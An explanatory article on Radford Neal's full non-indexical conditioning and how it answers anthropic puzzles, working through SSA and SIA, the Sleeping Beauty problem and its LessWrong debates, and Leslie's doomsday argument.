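# Radford Neal's full non-indexical conditioning as a reply to anthropic and doomsday arguments

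## Radford Neal, the self-sampling assumption and the rule he put in its place

Full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) is a rule for working out what you can infer about the world from your own existence. The Canadian statistician Radford Neal set it out in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). It belongs to what philosophers and cosmologists call anthropic reasoning, which deals with the bias that arises because people can only observe the parts of reality that can support observers. Hardly anyone disputes that this bias exists, but people disagree about how to correct for it, and some of the corrections have startling results. The doomsday argument, for example, concludes that humanity will probably die out sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests, just because you are alive now and not in a crowded far future.

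Under Neal's own rule, you update your beliefs on everything you remember, including trivial details, but you count it only as the fact that someone with exactly those memories exists, and ignore the fact that this person is you. He argued that this is ordinary probability theory, applied more thoroughly than usual, and that it removes the need for the special assumptions about observers that earlier writers had introduced.

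### Neal's work in statistics

Neal had made his name outside anthropic reasoning. Born in 1956, he earned two degrees in Calgary and worked on and off as a software engineer through the 1980s. In 1989 he began a doctorate at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He received it in 1995 and stayed at Toronto for the rest of his career, holding the Canada Research Chair in Statistics and Machine Learning from 2003 to 2016 and retiring in 2017.

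Much of Neal's work concerns Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for averaging over a probability distribution that is too complicated for algebra. A computer program moves at random from one possible setting of the unknown quantities to another, under a rule that makes it spend time in each region in proportion to that region's probability. The average over the settings it visits approximates the average over the whole distribution. Simple random wandering is slow, and in his thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal showed that a method based on simulated physics does better. The program gives its current position a random momentum, follows the resulting trajectory for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint.

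The best-known result of the thesis is about priors for neural networks. A Bayesian statistician starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs held before the data come in. The unknowns in a neural network are its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Nobody has beliefs about individual weights, but people do have beliefs about the function the network computes, such as whether it is smooth or how fast it wiggles. So Neal asked what kind of function a very large network computes when its weights are random.

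Take a network with a single hidden layer of H units between its input and its output. For an input x, the output is

f(x) = b + v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + v_H h_H(x)

where h₁(x) is the response of the first hidden unit, v₁ is the weight on its connection to the output, and b is a constant with a Gaussian (bell-curve) prior. Draw all the weights independently, and give the v's a mean of zero and a variance of σ²/H. Each term in the sum then has a variance of σ²/H times the average of h(x)². There are H such terms, so the H's cancel and the variance of the whole sum stays put however large the network grows. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent contributions of this kind approaches a Gaussian distribution, provided each has finite variance, which it does when the response of a hidden unit is bounded.

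The same argument works for several inputs at once. At any finite set of inputs the outputs become jointly Gaussian, which makes f a Gaussian process. The covariance between f(x) and f(x′) is the variance of b plus σ² times the average of h(x)h(x′). A prior over weights, which was hard to interpret, has become a prior over functions with an explicit covariance formula. In a later talk, *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), Neal pointed out that if you can compute the covariance, you can make predictions with matrix operations, without using the network.

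The result went largely unused for years, according to *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Researchers then extended it to much more complicated designs. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) credits Neal with the first link between wide networks and Gaussian processes. It lists extensions to deep networks, recurrent networks and transformers, along with uses such as ranking network designs without training them.

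Neal's paper on anthropic reasoning cites none of his earlier work. He issued it as a 53-page technical report, No. 0607 of the University of Toronto's Department of Statistics, dated 23 August 2006. The next day he deposited a preprint in the PhilSci Archive, a repository for philosophy of science, and he also put it on arXiv. He partially revised the paper in September 2007.

### Observers as random samples

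The paper opens with a simple example of a selection effect, a telephone poll that misses the opinions of people without telephones. Selection effects are harder to reason about when they depend on your own existence. On these, Neal argued mainly against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 book *Anthropic Bias* he considered coherent. He thought much of the other literature was too confused to discuss.

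Bostrom starts from the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist. The reference class might be all humans or all intelligent beings, and the assumption has no definite meaning until someone specifies the class.

A toy case shows what SSA does. Suppose a fair coin toss determined how many humans would ever exist, two if it landed Heads and ten if it landed Tails. Each human lives alone in a room, and the rooms are numbered from 1. You know all this, and you see a 2 on your door. How probable is Heads?

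The fact that room 2 has an occupant is about what the world contains, and it doesn't help you tell how the coin landed, because the room is occupied either way. The fact that the occupant is *you* is indexical information, meaning information about who, where or when you are. SSA uses this information by treating you as a random human, who has a 1 in 2 chance of being in room 2 if the coin landed Heads and a 1 in 10 chance if it landed Tails. The odds are therefore 5 to 1 in favour of Heads, which is a probability of 5/6.

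Suppose there are also eight intelligent aliens, who exist whichever way the coin landed. If the reference class is all intelligent beings, a random member has a 1 in 10 chance of being the human in room 2 under Heads and a 1 in 18 chance under Tails. The probability of Heads falls to 9/14, or about 0.64, only because you chose to count the aliens, since you have learned nothing new about the coin.

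Neal objected to SSA mainly because of this dependence on the reference class. Bostrom had compared choosing a reference class with choosing a prior, which Bayesians do routinely. Neal answered that a prior reflects beliefs about the world, whereas a decision to count the aliens reflects an ethical judgement, if anything. An ethical judgement should not change your estimate of how a coin landed. It is hard to see how Bostrom could reply in the toy case, because no fact about the rooms or the aliens determines whether the aliens belong in the class.

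Some people add a second assumption, the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. With humans as the reference class, SIA favours Tails by 10 to 2 before you look at the door. The number on the door then favours Heads by 5 to 1, which cancels the first factor and brings the probability back to 1/2. If you count the aliens too, SIA favours Tails by 18 to 10 and the door favours Heads by 18 to 10, so the answer is again 1/2.

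This is no accident of the numbers. Take two hypotheses, A and B, that are equally probable on ordinary grounds. Write C for the number of observers in the reference class and D for the number who have exactly your data, with a subscript for the hypothesis. SSA alone gives A a weight of D_A/C_A, the fraction of the class that shares your data. SIA multiplies this by C_A, which leaves D_A. So with both assumptions together,

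P(A given your data) = D_A / (D_A + D_B)

and the reference class has dropped out, as long as it was broad enough to include everyone who could have observed what you observed.

In a big enough universe, someone makes each possible misleading observation, so knowing only that *someone* observed a thing proves very little. SSA addresses this problem by letting you infer that your observations probably aren't misleading, because most observations aren't. SIA blocks the doomsday argument, but it also heavily favors any theory that predicts an enormous population. Neal thought both assumptions were ad hoc. He also thought that if SSA combined with SIA gives the right answer, and the reference class doesn't affect that answer, then reference classes probably aren't the best way to explain why it is right.

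### What to condition on

Neal's replacement, full non-indexical conditioning, starts from a principle that few Bayesians would question, that you should condition on all the information you have. In practice people leave most of it out for convenience. When you predict tomorrow's weather, you use the barometric pressure and ignore the name of your kindergarten teacher. Including the name would do no harm, because conditioning on an irrelevant fact changes nothing. In anthropic puzzles nobody is sure which facts are relevant, so Neal advises conditioning on your entire set of memories.

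Full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) means conditioning on the fact that someone in the universe has these memories. Neal deliberately leaves out the further fact that the memories are yours.

Neal has to explain why a rule for using all your information leaves out the indexical part. He argues that this part is redundant because your memories are so detailed that they already single you out in any ordinary situation. He makes the case with an imaginary experiment, which is worth going through slowly because every later application of the rule repeats the same calculation.

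### The coin-flip experiment

You and some other people are subjects in an experiment. You don't know the number of subjects, N, but based on what you know about budgets for such experiments, you consider every value from 1 to 20 equally likely. Each subject goes to a separate room without seeing the others, flips a fair coin three times and writes down the results. You write down HTT (heads, tails, tails). What should you now believe about N?

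One tempting approach is to condition on the fact that some subject recorded HTT. Each subject fails to get that sequence with probability 7/8, so at least one of n subjects gets it with probability 1 − (7/8)^n, which is 0.125 for one subject and about 0.93 for twenty. The prior is the same for every n, so the new probability of each n is its value divided by the sum of the values for n = 1 to 20, about 13.48. This gives 0.0093 for n = 1 and 0.0690 for n = 20.

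Neal rejects this for two reasons. You had to record *some* sequence, so it shouldn't matter which one. And your being recruited at all should favour large experiments by more than it does here. The answer also depends on how many times everybody flips, which is a clue to what has gone wrong. Twenty subjects are about twice as probable as one subject after one flip, 7.4 times as probable after three flips, and 19.8 times after ten, but flipping for longer shouldn't make anyone think the experiment is bigger.

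Including indexical information corrects the calculation. Suppose the experimenters pick their subjects from a pool of M people, where M is more than 20. If they want n subjects, your chance of being one of them is n/M. Your chance of then flipping HTT is 1/8, whatever n is. M and 1/8 are the same for every n, so they cancel, and the probability of n subjects is proportional to n. The numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 210, so that probability is n/210.

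FNC arrives at the same place without any mention of you. You know a good deal more than that someone recorded HTT. You know that someone did so who has your age and your hair colour, went to a school just like yours, shares your taste in music and holds your opinion of rice pudding. Let e be the chance that a given subject matches you in every such respect and also flips HTT. (Neal writes this as a tiny number ε times 1/8.) The chance that at least one of n subjects matches is then 1 − (1 − e)^n, exactly the formula from before with e in place of 1/8. Multiplying it out gives

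1 − (1 − e)^n = ne − n(n − 1)e²/2 + …

When e is tiny, e² is so much smaller that only the first term matters. With twenty subjects and an e of one in a million, which is far too high for a lifetime of memories, ne is off by about one part in a hundred thousand. With an e of 1/8 the approximation fails, since 20 × 1/8 is 2.5 and a probability can't exceed 1. This is because ne is the expected number of matching subjects. It overstates the chance of at least one match only because it counts cases with two or more matches more than once, and such cases practically never occur with memories as detailed as yours.

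So the probability of n subjects is proportional to ne. Since e is the same for every n, it cancels, and the answer is again n/210.

| Number of subjects | Prior probability | Given only that some subject recorded HTT | Given all your memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0093 | 0.0048 |
| 5 | 0.0500 | 0.0361 | 0.0238 |
| 10 | 0.0500 | 0.0546 | 0.0476 |
| 20 | 0.0500 | 0.0690 | 0.0952 |

This also explains the effect of the extra flips. Your memories amount to a very long additional string of coin flips. The first method gave the wrong answer because it used only three flips, and two subjects could easily have the same record of three. Its answer gets closer to the right one as the record gets longer.

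### Where the rules come apart

The experiment is a fairly weak test of FNC against its rivals. The M people in the pool exist however many of them take part, so a defender of SSA can take the whole pool as the reference class and also get n/210. If the reference class is only the subjects, SSA leaves every number at 1/20, so its answer still depends on the choice of reference class. The rules differ more sharply when the hypotheses imply different numbers of observers. This happens in the numbered rooms case and, on a smaller scale, in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a coin toss determines how many times a person wakes.

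In the rooms example, before you look at your door, the chance that someone has your memories is about 2e if the coin landed Heads, since two people might have them, and about 10e if it landed Tails. FNC therefore gives Heads a probability of 1/6. After you see the 2, only the occupant of room 2 could have your memories, and there is one either way, so the probability of Heads returns to 1/2. FNC gives the same answers as SSA with SIA at both stages, without requiring you to decide whether the aliens count.

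Neal shows that the match between FNC and SSA combined with SIA is general. Suppose hypothesis A implies C_A observers who might have had your memories, each with a tiny chance e_A of having them, and likewise for B. SIA weights A by C_A, and SSA then multiplies that by e_A, the chance that a random observer has your memories. The product, C_A × e_A, is very nearly the probability that anyone with your memories exists, which is the weight FNC uses. The formula also covers hypotheses that differ in e as well as in the number of observers.

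Someone who prefers SSA alone has to explain what further information justifies the different answer. The only candidate Neal can think of is a kind of "Full Indexical Conditioning", in which each person has a unique essence as well as memories, and somehow knows which essence is theirs. He calls such essences "mystical" and sees no reason to introduce them unless the answers without them turn out to be implausible. He adds that anyone who did believe in them would find it hard not to accept SIA along with SSA, presumably because a world with more people has more chances to include the one with your essence. Accepting both gives the same results as FNC, so the essences would not change the answer.

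A more practical worry is that nobody could calculate the probability that a person with your exact memories exists. Neal's rule only requires knowing how that probability compares between hypotheses, and in the coin-flip experiment e cancelled out. For larger questions, he suggests dividing your memories into two parts. Conditioning on your scientific knowledge, which you share with many people, turns your primitive prior into what scientists would ordinarily call their prior. You then condition on the remaining memories, which make you unique, and any anthropic effects come from this second step.

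Neal treats a probability as a justified degree of belief, so it doesn't have to come from a physical process like a coin flip. He says that readers may replace the coin in any of his examples with the question whether the 1,341,735th digit of π is even, so long as the people involved don't know the answer. The digit isn't random, but their ignorance of it is enough for the rule to work.

The rule does need ne to stay close to zero. That condition fails in a universe big enough to contain a duplicate observer, someone else with exactly your memories. The expected number of such people can keep growing, but the probability that at least one exists cannot exceed 1.

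## Sleeping Beauty: why Neal answers one third

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her briefly on Monday. If a fair coin lands Heads, she then sleeps until Wednesday. If it lands Tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Either way, they wake her on Wednesday and tell her the experiment is over. Beauty knows all this in advance, but she cannot tell from the room what day it is. When she wakes before Wednesday, what probability should she give to Heads?

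The philosopher Adam Elga published the puzzle in 2000 and answered 1/3, which makes him a thirder. David Lewis, a halfer, replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. He argued that Beauty should give Heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday and keep that probability when she wakes up, because she already knew she would wake up at least once however the coin landed and so learns nothing new.

The simplest argument for 1/3 counts awakenings. If the researchers ran the experiment a thousand times, there would be about 500 awakenings after Heads and 1,000 after Tails, so a third of them would follow Heads. Elga instead considers what Beauty should believe if someone tells her on Monday that it is Monday. The researchers might not have tossed the coin yet, so she should give Heads a probability of 1/2. "Heads and Monday" and "Tails and Monday" are therefore equally probable. "Tails and Monday" and "Tails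 and Tuesday" are also equally probable, because she can't tell them apart. All three possibilities are then equally probable, and only one includes Heads, so the probability of Heads is 1/3.

If Beauty starts with a probability of 1/2 for Heads, as Lewis argues, then learning that it is Monday should raise that probability to 2/3, because Monday was certain under Heads and only half probable under Tails. Neal finds this ridiculous, because Beauty is now just someone who has had a good night's sleep and has to predict a fair coin toss. It shouldn't matter that the toss will also determine whether she loses a memory.

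### Two chances for one experience

Neal's main argument is against Lewis's premise that Beauty learns nothing. Under FNC, every detail of her experience counts as evidence. A fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. Her heart rate and blood sugar will also differ a little between the two days, which will slightly affect her thoughts.

None of this helps her work out what day it is. But let p be the probability that any given awakening produces exactly the experience she is having now. If the coin landed Heads, she wakes once, and the probability that this experience ever occurs is p. If it landed Tails, she wakes twice, and the probability is very nearly 2p. The experience is twice as probable under Tails, so the probability of Heads is 1/3.

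This is the coin-flip experiment again, with awakenings instead of subjects, and with the fly among the details that make each one practically unrepeatable.

Lewis and Elga both described the two awakenings as if they could be exactly alike. Neal objects that this changes the problem, because a drug that erases a day's memories is only mildly fantastic, while two days of experience that match in every detail may be impossible in principle. He suspects that people add to the confusion by imagining a single Beauty who somehow exists at two moments.

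### The Prince and the sailor's child

Neal has two further arguments that don't depend on the fly. In one, he compares your conclusions with those of a companion observer, an imagined person who shares your information. If you have both pooled everything you know and still disagree about a matter of fact, at least one of you has probably reasoned badly.

A Prince sleeps in the same room as Beauty. The researchers wake him on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands, and erase his memory in between. Suppose he wakes up and sees that Beauty is awake too. Under Heads she is awake on only one of his two days, so the probability of seeing this is 1/2, compared with 1 under Tails. The Prince must therefore assign Heads a probability of 1/3.

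The Prince tells Beauty his answer. She can't fault his reasoning and knows nothing that he doesn't, so Neal concludes that she should agree with him. She should still agree if the Prince is behind a curtain, because she can work out what he would say. Neal then asks whether it could really matter if there were no Prince.

A halfer can reply that the Prince might have woken to find Beauty asleep, whereas Beauty could never have found herself asleep. One halfer who debated Neal on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, accepted that Beauty and the Prince would go on disagreeing because of their different perspectives, but granted that this counted in favour of FNC. It is a serious drawback of the halfer's position, because they would have to keep different beliefs about the same coin even though neither could name a fact that the other had missed.

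The Prince also makes trouble for the self-sampling assumption. SSA alone gives Beauty 1/2 if her reference class contains only her own awakenings, but it gives the Prince 1/3 if his class contains only his. To make them agree, you have to put both of them in one class. Under Heads there are then three awakenings, one of which is Beauty's. Under Tails there are four, and two are hers. So she gives Heads

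(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/4) = 2/5

and the Prince, doing the same sums from his side, also gets 2/5. Hardly anyone has wanted to defend this number, and it depends on how many companions there are. A second Prince would make it 3/8. It also abandons the idea that made 1/2 attractive, which was that Beauty learns nothing. If the class includes every awakening of every human being, SSA alone gives almost exactly 1/3.

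Neal's other argument, the Sailor's Child problem, involves no memory loss. A sailor divides his time between two ports, and a woman in each wants to have his child. He tosses a coin. If it lands Tails, he will have a child with each woman. If it lands Heads, he will have only one, with the woman whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, a book he hasn't read. You are his child. You know how he made the decision, but you don't know which city comes first or whether you have a half-sibling. What is the probability that you are his only child?

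Your mother had a 1/2 chance of being the one to have a child under Heads and was certain to have one under Tails, so the probability of Heads is 1/3. Your mother, the companion observer in this story, would assign Heads the same probability. If you later find a copy of the book and see that your city comes first, you learn that the sailor would have had you either way, and the probability of Heads goes back to 1/2. This corresponds to Beauty's learning that it is Monday.

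The answer for the child is very hard to dispute, but the comparison with Beauty is easier to challenge, since the child might never have existed, whereas Beauty was always going to wake up. Neal thinks of the Monday and Tuesday awakenings as two "children" of the Beauty who went to sleep on Sunday. On that view, this particular awakening, with its fly, might never have happened either. Neal had expected the example to end the argument, but he later admitted on LessWrong that people who make philosophical arguments typically expect that and are typically wrong.

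### Van Horn's formula

The LessWrong debate began in May 2018, when *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?* (Van Horn, 2018) formalized Neal's argument. Van Horn had been a firm halfer until reading Neal's paper, and credited it with the first explanation of what Beauty knows on waking that she didn't know on Sunday.

Suppose that the experiences on the two days are independent, and that each day has a probability p of producing the experience Beauty is having. Under Heads, the probability that it occurs is p. Under Tails it is p + p − p², where the last term avoids counting the case in which it occurs on both days twice. The coin is fair, so the probability of Heads is

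p / (p + 2p − p²) = 1/(3 − p)

For a human being, p is minuscule, so the answer is greater than 1/3 by an amount too small to notice. But p can be large if Beauty is an AI that receives only a string of random bits after waking. Before the first bit arrives, every awakening is the same, so p is 1, and each new bit then halves it.

| Random bits received | p | Probability of Heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 |
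| 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 = 0.400 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4/11 ≈ 0.364 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/23 ≈ 0.348 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | ≈ 0.3334 |

The experiences on the two days don't have to be independent. Let q be the probability, if the coin landed Tails, that Beauty's other awakening contains the same experience as this one. Her probability of Heads is then 1/(3 − q). Researchers could make the days differ by taking a black and a white marble, leaving one at random beside the bed on Monday, and replacing it with the other if they wake her on Tuesday. Then q is 0 and the answer is exactly 1/3. If Beauty is an AI and the researchers control all her inputs, they can make the two days identical, so that q is 1 and the answer is 1/2. They can produce any answer between 1/3 and 1/2 by choosing at random between these two arrangements.

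So FNC agrees with the halfers when nothing distinguishes the awakenings, and with the thirders when something does. Several readers found this suspicious. One asked how a random bit could lower the probability of Heads from 1/2 to 2/5 when a 0 and a 1 have the same effect, and why Beauty doesn't already assign 2/5 if she knows she will do so whichever bit she sees.

Van Horn's *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2* (2018) answers that the usual principle, that your present belief should be the average of your possible future beliefs, applies when the possible observations exclude each other, which they don't here. Under Tails, the first bit can be a 0 on one day and a 1 on the other, making both "a 0 came first on some day" and "a 1 came first on some day" true. Each statement has probability 5/8, so the two probabilities add up to 5/4. Given either statement, the probability of Heads is 2/5,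 and the weighted sum still equals the prior probability of Heads, since 5/8 × 2/5 + 5/8 × 2/5 = 1/2.

The arithmetic is consistent, but the result is still odd. The oddity is related to an inconsistency that the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong finds in FNC. In the comments on the second post, a critic pointed out that any one awakened Beauty sees only one bit, and that its value isn't correlated with anything interesting. The critic also objected to the sharp distinction between identical and nearly identical experiences. Suppose Beauty sees a dot in the exact centre of her vision on Monday and very slightly to the right of it on Tuesday. If she can't notice the shift, it is hard to believe that it should affect her view of the coin.

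Neal replied that he wasn't sure how people should reason in a world where duplicates were common, but that Beauty doesn't live in one. Her memory loss is the only unusual thing about her, so ordinary methods should give the right answer, and a more general theory should preserve it, just as relativity preserved Newtonian answers to everyday problems. This is a reasonable defence of 1/3 for a human Beauty, whose experiences are rich from the moment she wakes, but it doesn't explain why the AI's first random bit should matter.

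### Is it the right probability?

Chris Leong, another LessWrong writer, accepted the arithmetic but thought it gave a probability nobody was asking about. In a comment on Van Horn's first post, Leong compared it to a classic puzzle that asks for the probability that a man's two sons were born on the same day of the week, given that at least one was born on a Tuesday. Of the 49 equally probable combinations of days, 13 include a Tuesday, and only one of those 13 has both sons born on a Tuesday, so the usual answer is 1/13. But if you ask one son, chosen at random, what day he was born on and he says Tuesday, the answer is 1/7, because you have learned nothing about his brother.

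Leong thought that Beauty is in the second situation and that FNC treats her as if she were in the first. When she wakes and sees the bits 111, she learns what happened on one of the days when she is awake, but FNC uses only the fact that 111 happened at least once. The resulting figure of 8/23 would be useful if she had decided on Sunday to guess only when she saw 111. If she had decided to guess when she saw either of two sequences, the figure would be 4/11. If she had decided to guess no matter what she saw, it would be 1/2, and Leong couldn't see why she should care about any of the other plans.

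Neal answered that Beauty doesn't need to plan to guess only some of the times she wakes. She has little else to do, so she can work out the probability every time. He also said that in the problem about the sons, you have to take into account how you came to hear about the Tuesday, because that is part of your information.

Leong then made the case more like Beauty's. You meet one son on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and someone wipes your memory in between. The boy in front of you says that he was born on a Tuesday. Neal answered 1/7, which Leong also considered correct and which follows from FNC. In twelve of the combinations exactly one son was born on a Tuesday, so only one meeting could match this one in every detail, including the specks of dust on the mirror. In one combination both sons were, so either meeting could match. The probability that both were born on a Tuesday is therefore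 2/(12 + 2), or 1/7. You get 1/13 only if you ignore details like the dust. Leong's example is thus an objection to conditioning on a few coarse facts, which Neal also rejects, and only a weak objection to conditioning on everything.

The LessWrong writer dadadarren made a subtler objection, that FNC still contains a hidden sampling process. Suppose you ask a couple with two children to bring a boy if they have one. They bring a boy, and he mentions that he was born on a Wednesday. The probability that both children are boys is 1/3, and the day makes no difference. Now suppose you ask another couple with two children to bring a boy born on a Wednesday if they have one, and they bring one. The probability is now 13/27, because a couple with two boys is more likely than a couple with one to have a boy born on a Wednesday. You learn in both cases that the couple has a boy born on a Wednesday,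 but the probabilities differ because you learn it in different ways.

According to dadadarren, FNC treats Beauty's experience like the second request, as if someone had specified it in advance, searched the world for it and found it, when in fact she just opened her eyes. Replying to a similar argument elsewhere on the site, Neal said that needing to know what question someone was asking is only a special case of needing to use all your information. In his view, Beauty's information is all her perceptions, and there is nothing subtle about how she got them.

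This deals with the two couples, because a full description of what happened would include your request. It is less convincing for Beauty, because nobody requested anything and the dispute is about whether "someone has this experience" is a fair translation of "I have this experience". Neal can show that the translation is harmless in ordinary life, where nobody else shares your memories. But that won't convince someone who thinks words like "I" and "now" can't be translated this way that it is also harmless in Beauty's case.

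### What the bets show

Many thirders appeal to betting. In Neal's version, someone offers Beauty a bet at every awakening that pays her $2 if the coin landed Tails and loses her $3 if it landed Heads. A thirder expects to gain 2 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3, or about 33 cents, and accepts. A halfer expects to lose 50 cents and refuses. Accepting is the better policy, since it gains $4 in a Tails experiment and loses $3 in a Heads one. Beauty can work this out on Sunday, so a halfer endorses the policy on Sunday and then has to reject it on Monday.

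Van Horn called such arguments a red herring. A halfer can reason that she will make the same choice at both awakenings, so under Tails she is choosing for two days and stands to win $4. She then expects to gain 50 cents and accepts the bet. Van Horn's second post shows that Beauty can also bet correctly with 1/(3 − q), whatever q is, as long as she doubles the payoff when both awakenings are the same. The bets alone can't refute the halfer's method, since it gives the right ones, but Neal disagreed with it because Beauty makes two separate decisions, even if they usually come out the same.

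Neal proposed another bet to challenge halfers more directly. He first described it in a comment on a 2015 blog post by the physicist Luboš Motl and repeated it under Van Horn's first post. Beauty can send her brother a message about how to bet on the coin. He will receive it only after Tuesday, and if she sends two messages, he will get only the second. One available bet wins $90 on Tails and loses $100 on Heads, and the other wins $90 on Heads and loses $100 on Tails. The brother will bet once on a fair coin, so each bet loses $5 on average and Beauty should tell him to take neither.

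A thirder gives equal probabilities to "Heads and Monday", "Tails and Monday" and "Tails and Tuesday". She can ignore "Tails and Monday", because Tuesday's message will replace anything she sends then. The other two cases are equally probable, so she correctly recommends neither bet. A halfer like Lewis gives the three cases probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. After ignoring "Tails and Monday", she thinks Heads is twice as probable as Tails, expects the bet on Heads to gain about $27, and wrongly recommends it to her brother.

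A halfer in the comments replied that both Tails awakenings will certainly happen if the coin lands Tails, so each of the three cases has a 1/2 chance of occurring. Ignoring one of the Tails awakenings then leaves Heads and Tails equally probable. This resolves the problem with the bet, but the three probabilities add up to 3/2, so they can't be Beauty's probabilities for what is happening now. Neal's example is still a problem for a halfer who, like Lewis, does assign such probabilities.

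Thirders can lose money too. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, describes a pair of bets that guarantees a loss. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that pays $8 on Heads and costs $7 on Tails. At each awakening, she can say "deal" to a second bet. It costs $9 on Heads, and on Tails it pays $6 once, provided she says "deal" at both awakenings. Suppose she is a thirder who considers what her present choice would cause, and she is confident that she will say "deal" both times. Each acceptance then seems to earn the whole $6, so she expects to gain 6 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3, or about $1. She accepts, and loses $1 overall however the coin landed.

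### Why philosophers still disagree

Schwarz says the problem has divided philosophers for more than 20 years, and he doubts that one side has simply miscalculated. He argues that Beauty's evidence on waking supports Heads to degree 1/3, but that she should still believe it to degree 1/2, because what you ought to believe also depends on what you believed before.

Schwarz asks which way of revising Beauty's beliefs would make them most accurate on average, as judged on Sunday. If the coin lands Tails, she will hold the new belief twice. The most accurate belief in Heads is 1/3 if both occasions count in full, and 1/2 if they share the weight of a single occasion. Schwarz prefers to share the weight because otherwise, he says, someone undecided about a physical theory in which people constantly split into copies would have to grow more and more confident in it without seeing any relevant evidence.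 He also accepts that Beauty should raise her belief in Heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, a consequence Neal called ridiculous.

Schwarz stipulates that Beauty's internal state on Tuesday morning exactly matches her state on Monday morning, the assumption Neal wants to drop. FNC also gives 1/2 in that version, since q is 1. But the stipulation doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Schwarz's method still gives 1/2 in a variant where coloured paper on the wall makes the two days look different. He says that whatever Beauty notices on waking is irrelevant to the coin from Sunday's point of view. This is true if she asks on Sunday whether she will see a certain fly when she wakes up on Monday. But Neal thinks she should ask whether she will see it at any awakening, and the answer to that depends on the coin.

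## The doomsday argument: why Neal rejects it

When Lewis's version of Beauty learns that it is Monday, she raises her probability of Heads from 1/2 to 2/3. She is at the start of the experiment, and she concludes that there is probably no second awakening to come. The doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to the human race. If humanity is going to spread through the galaxy, you are one of the very earliest humans. That seems unlikely, so you conclude that humanity probably won't spread through the galaxy.

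The philosopher John Leslie defended the argument in a 1996 book and credited it to the physicist Brandon Carter. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had published another version in 1993, but Neal sets it aside because he thinks it depends on an unsupported intuition that being so early is surprising. Leslie's version becomes a definite calculation once you accept SSA, so you can look for the step that goes wrong.

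### Leslie's calculation

Let N be the total number of humans who will ever be born, and let r be your birth rank, or place in the order of births. In Neal's example, you think humanity will either destroy itself soon, making N = 10¹¹ (a hundred billion), or colonise the galaxy, making N = 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion). On ordinary evidence, you give each future a probability of 1/2. Your r is about 6 × 10¹⁰.

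With all humans as the reference class, SSA tells you to reason as if you might have been any of them. Your chance of having this particular rank is therefore 1 in 10¹¹ if humanity ends soon and 1 in 10¹⁴ if it colonises the galaxy, so

P(10¹⁴ humans, given your rank) = (1/2 × 1/10¹⁴) / (1/2 × 1/10¹¹ + 1/2 × 1/10¹⁴) = 1/1001

The probability of colonising the galaxy has fallen from 1/2 to about 0.001, although you have learned nothing about asteroids, weapons or spaceflight. For a larger future, with 10¹⁰ people around each of 10¹⁰ stars, the odds against it grow by a factor of a billion.

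The argument is more attractive than this makes it sound. Suppose every human who ever lives guesses that the total will be no more than ten times their own birth rank. Nine-tenths of them will be right, whatever the total is, so it is natural to think you should make the same guess.

### Reasons to distrust the answer

Neal considered the conclusion absurd even before working out what was wrong with it, mainly because it depends on who counts as human. The reference class might include only *Homo sapiens*, or extinct species of *Homo* as well, or the other great apes. If apes belong in it only when they are clever enough, the argument would make humanity's chances of reaching the stars depend partly on research into whether apes can learn language. The same problem arises with our descendants, who may colonise the galaxy only after they have put computers in their brains. If people with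 such implants don't count, the argument may not lower the probability of colonisation at all.

Even if everyone agreed on the reference class, the doomsday argument would count strange things as evidence. Suppose archaeologists discover that an extra 10¹¹ people lived in China between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago. Your birth rank rises to 1.6 × 10¹¹, which is more than the smaller total, so you would probably revise that total to 2 × 10¹¹ and leave the larger one at 10¹⁴. The odds of colonising the galaxy then improve from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, though it is hard to see why a discovery about ancient China should double them.

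Bostrom's comparison between choosing a reference class and choosing a prior doesn't help much here. A prior for N includes beliefs about how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and about whether a species that evolved to compete will destroy itself once it has the technology. People who disagree about these can look for evidence, but no evidence could settle whether someone with a brain implant belongs in the reference class. In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik similarly objects that reference classes don't correspond to anything physically real.

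Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument should persuade only people who already use a very inclusive reference class, and that nobody is rationally obliged to use one. This lets him keep SSA without predicting doom, but Neal objects that it also means two people who agree on every fact about asteroids and weapons can reasonably disagree about human survival by a factor of a thousand.

He also asks why SSA should apply to individuals. People have discussed the doomsday argument for years, so perhaps the relevant unit is an intellectual community. There were many such communities in the past, and modern communications have merged them into one. If civilisation collapsed without killing everyone, there would be many again, whereas a galactic civilisation would probably stay in touch and remain a single community. If we count communities instead of people, the same logic makes colonisation *more*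 probable.

Birth order isn't essential to the argument either. Someone in a Himalayan village of about 100 people might learn from visitors that it is the highest permanent settlement in the world, without learning whether the world contains a few million people or a few billion. A random person is a thousand times less likely to be one of the hundred highest if there are a few billion people than if there are a few million. By the doomsday logic, the villager should therefore become nearly certain that there are only a few million.

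You can also run the argument backwards. In Neal's example, an asteroid is about to kill everyone, and you are alone on South Georgia Island, on the far side of the Earth from the point of impact. The shock wave will reach you last, so you will be the last human to die. This would be an extraordinary coincidence if billions of people had lived before you. Neal says that, by this reasoning, you should start to suspect that someone faked the population statistics and that the accepted history of the human race is wrong.

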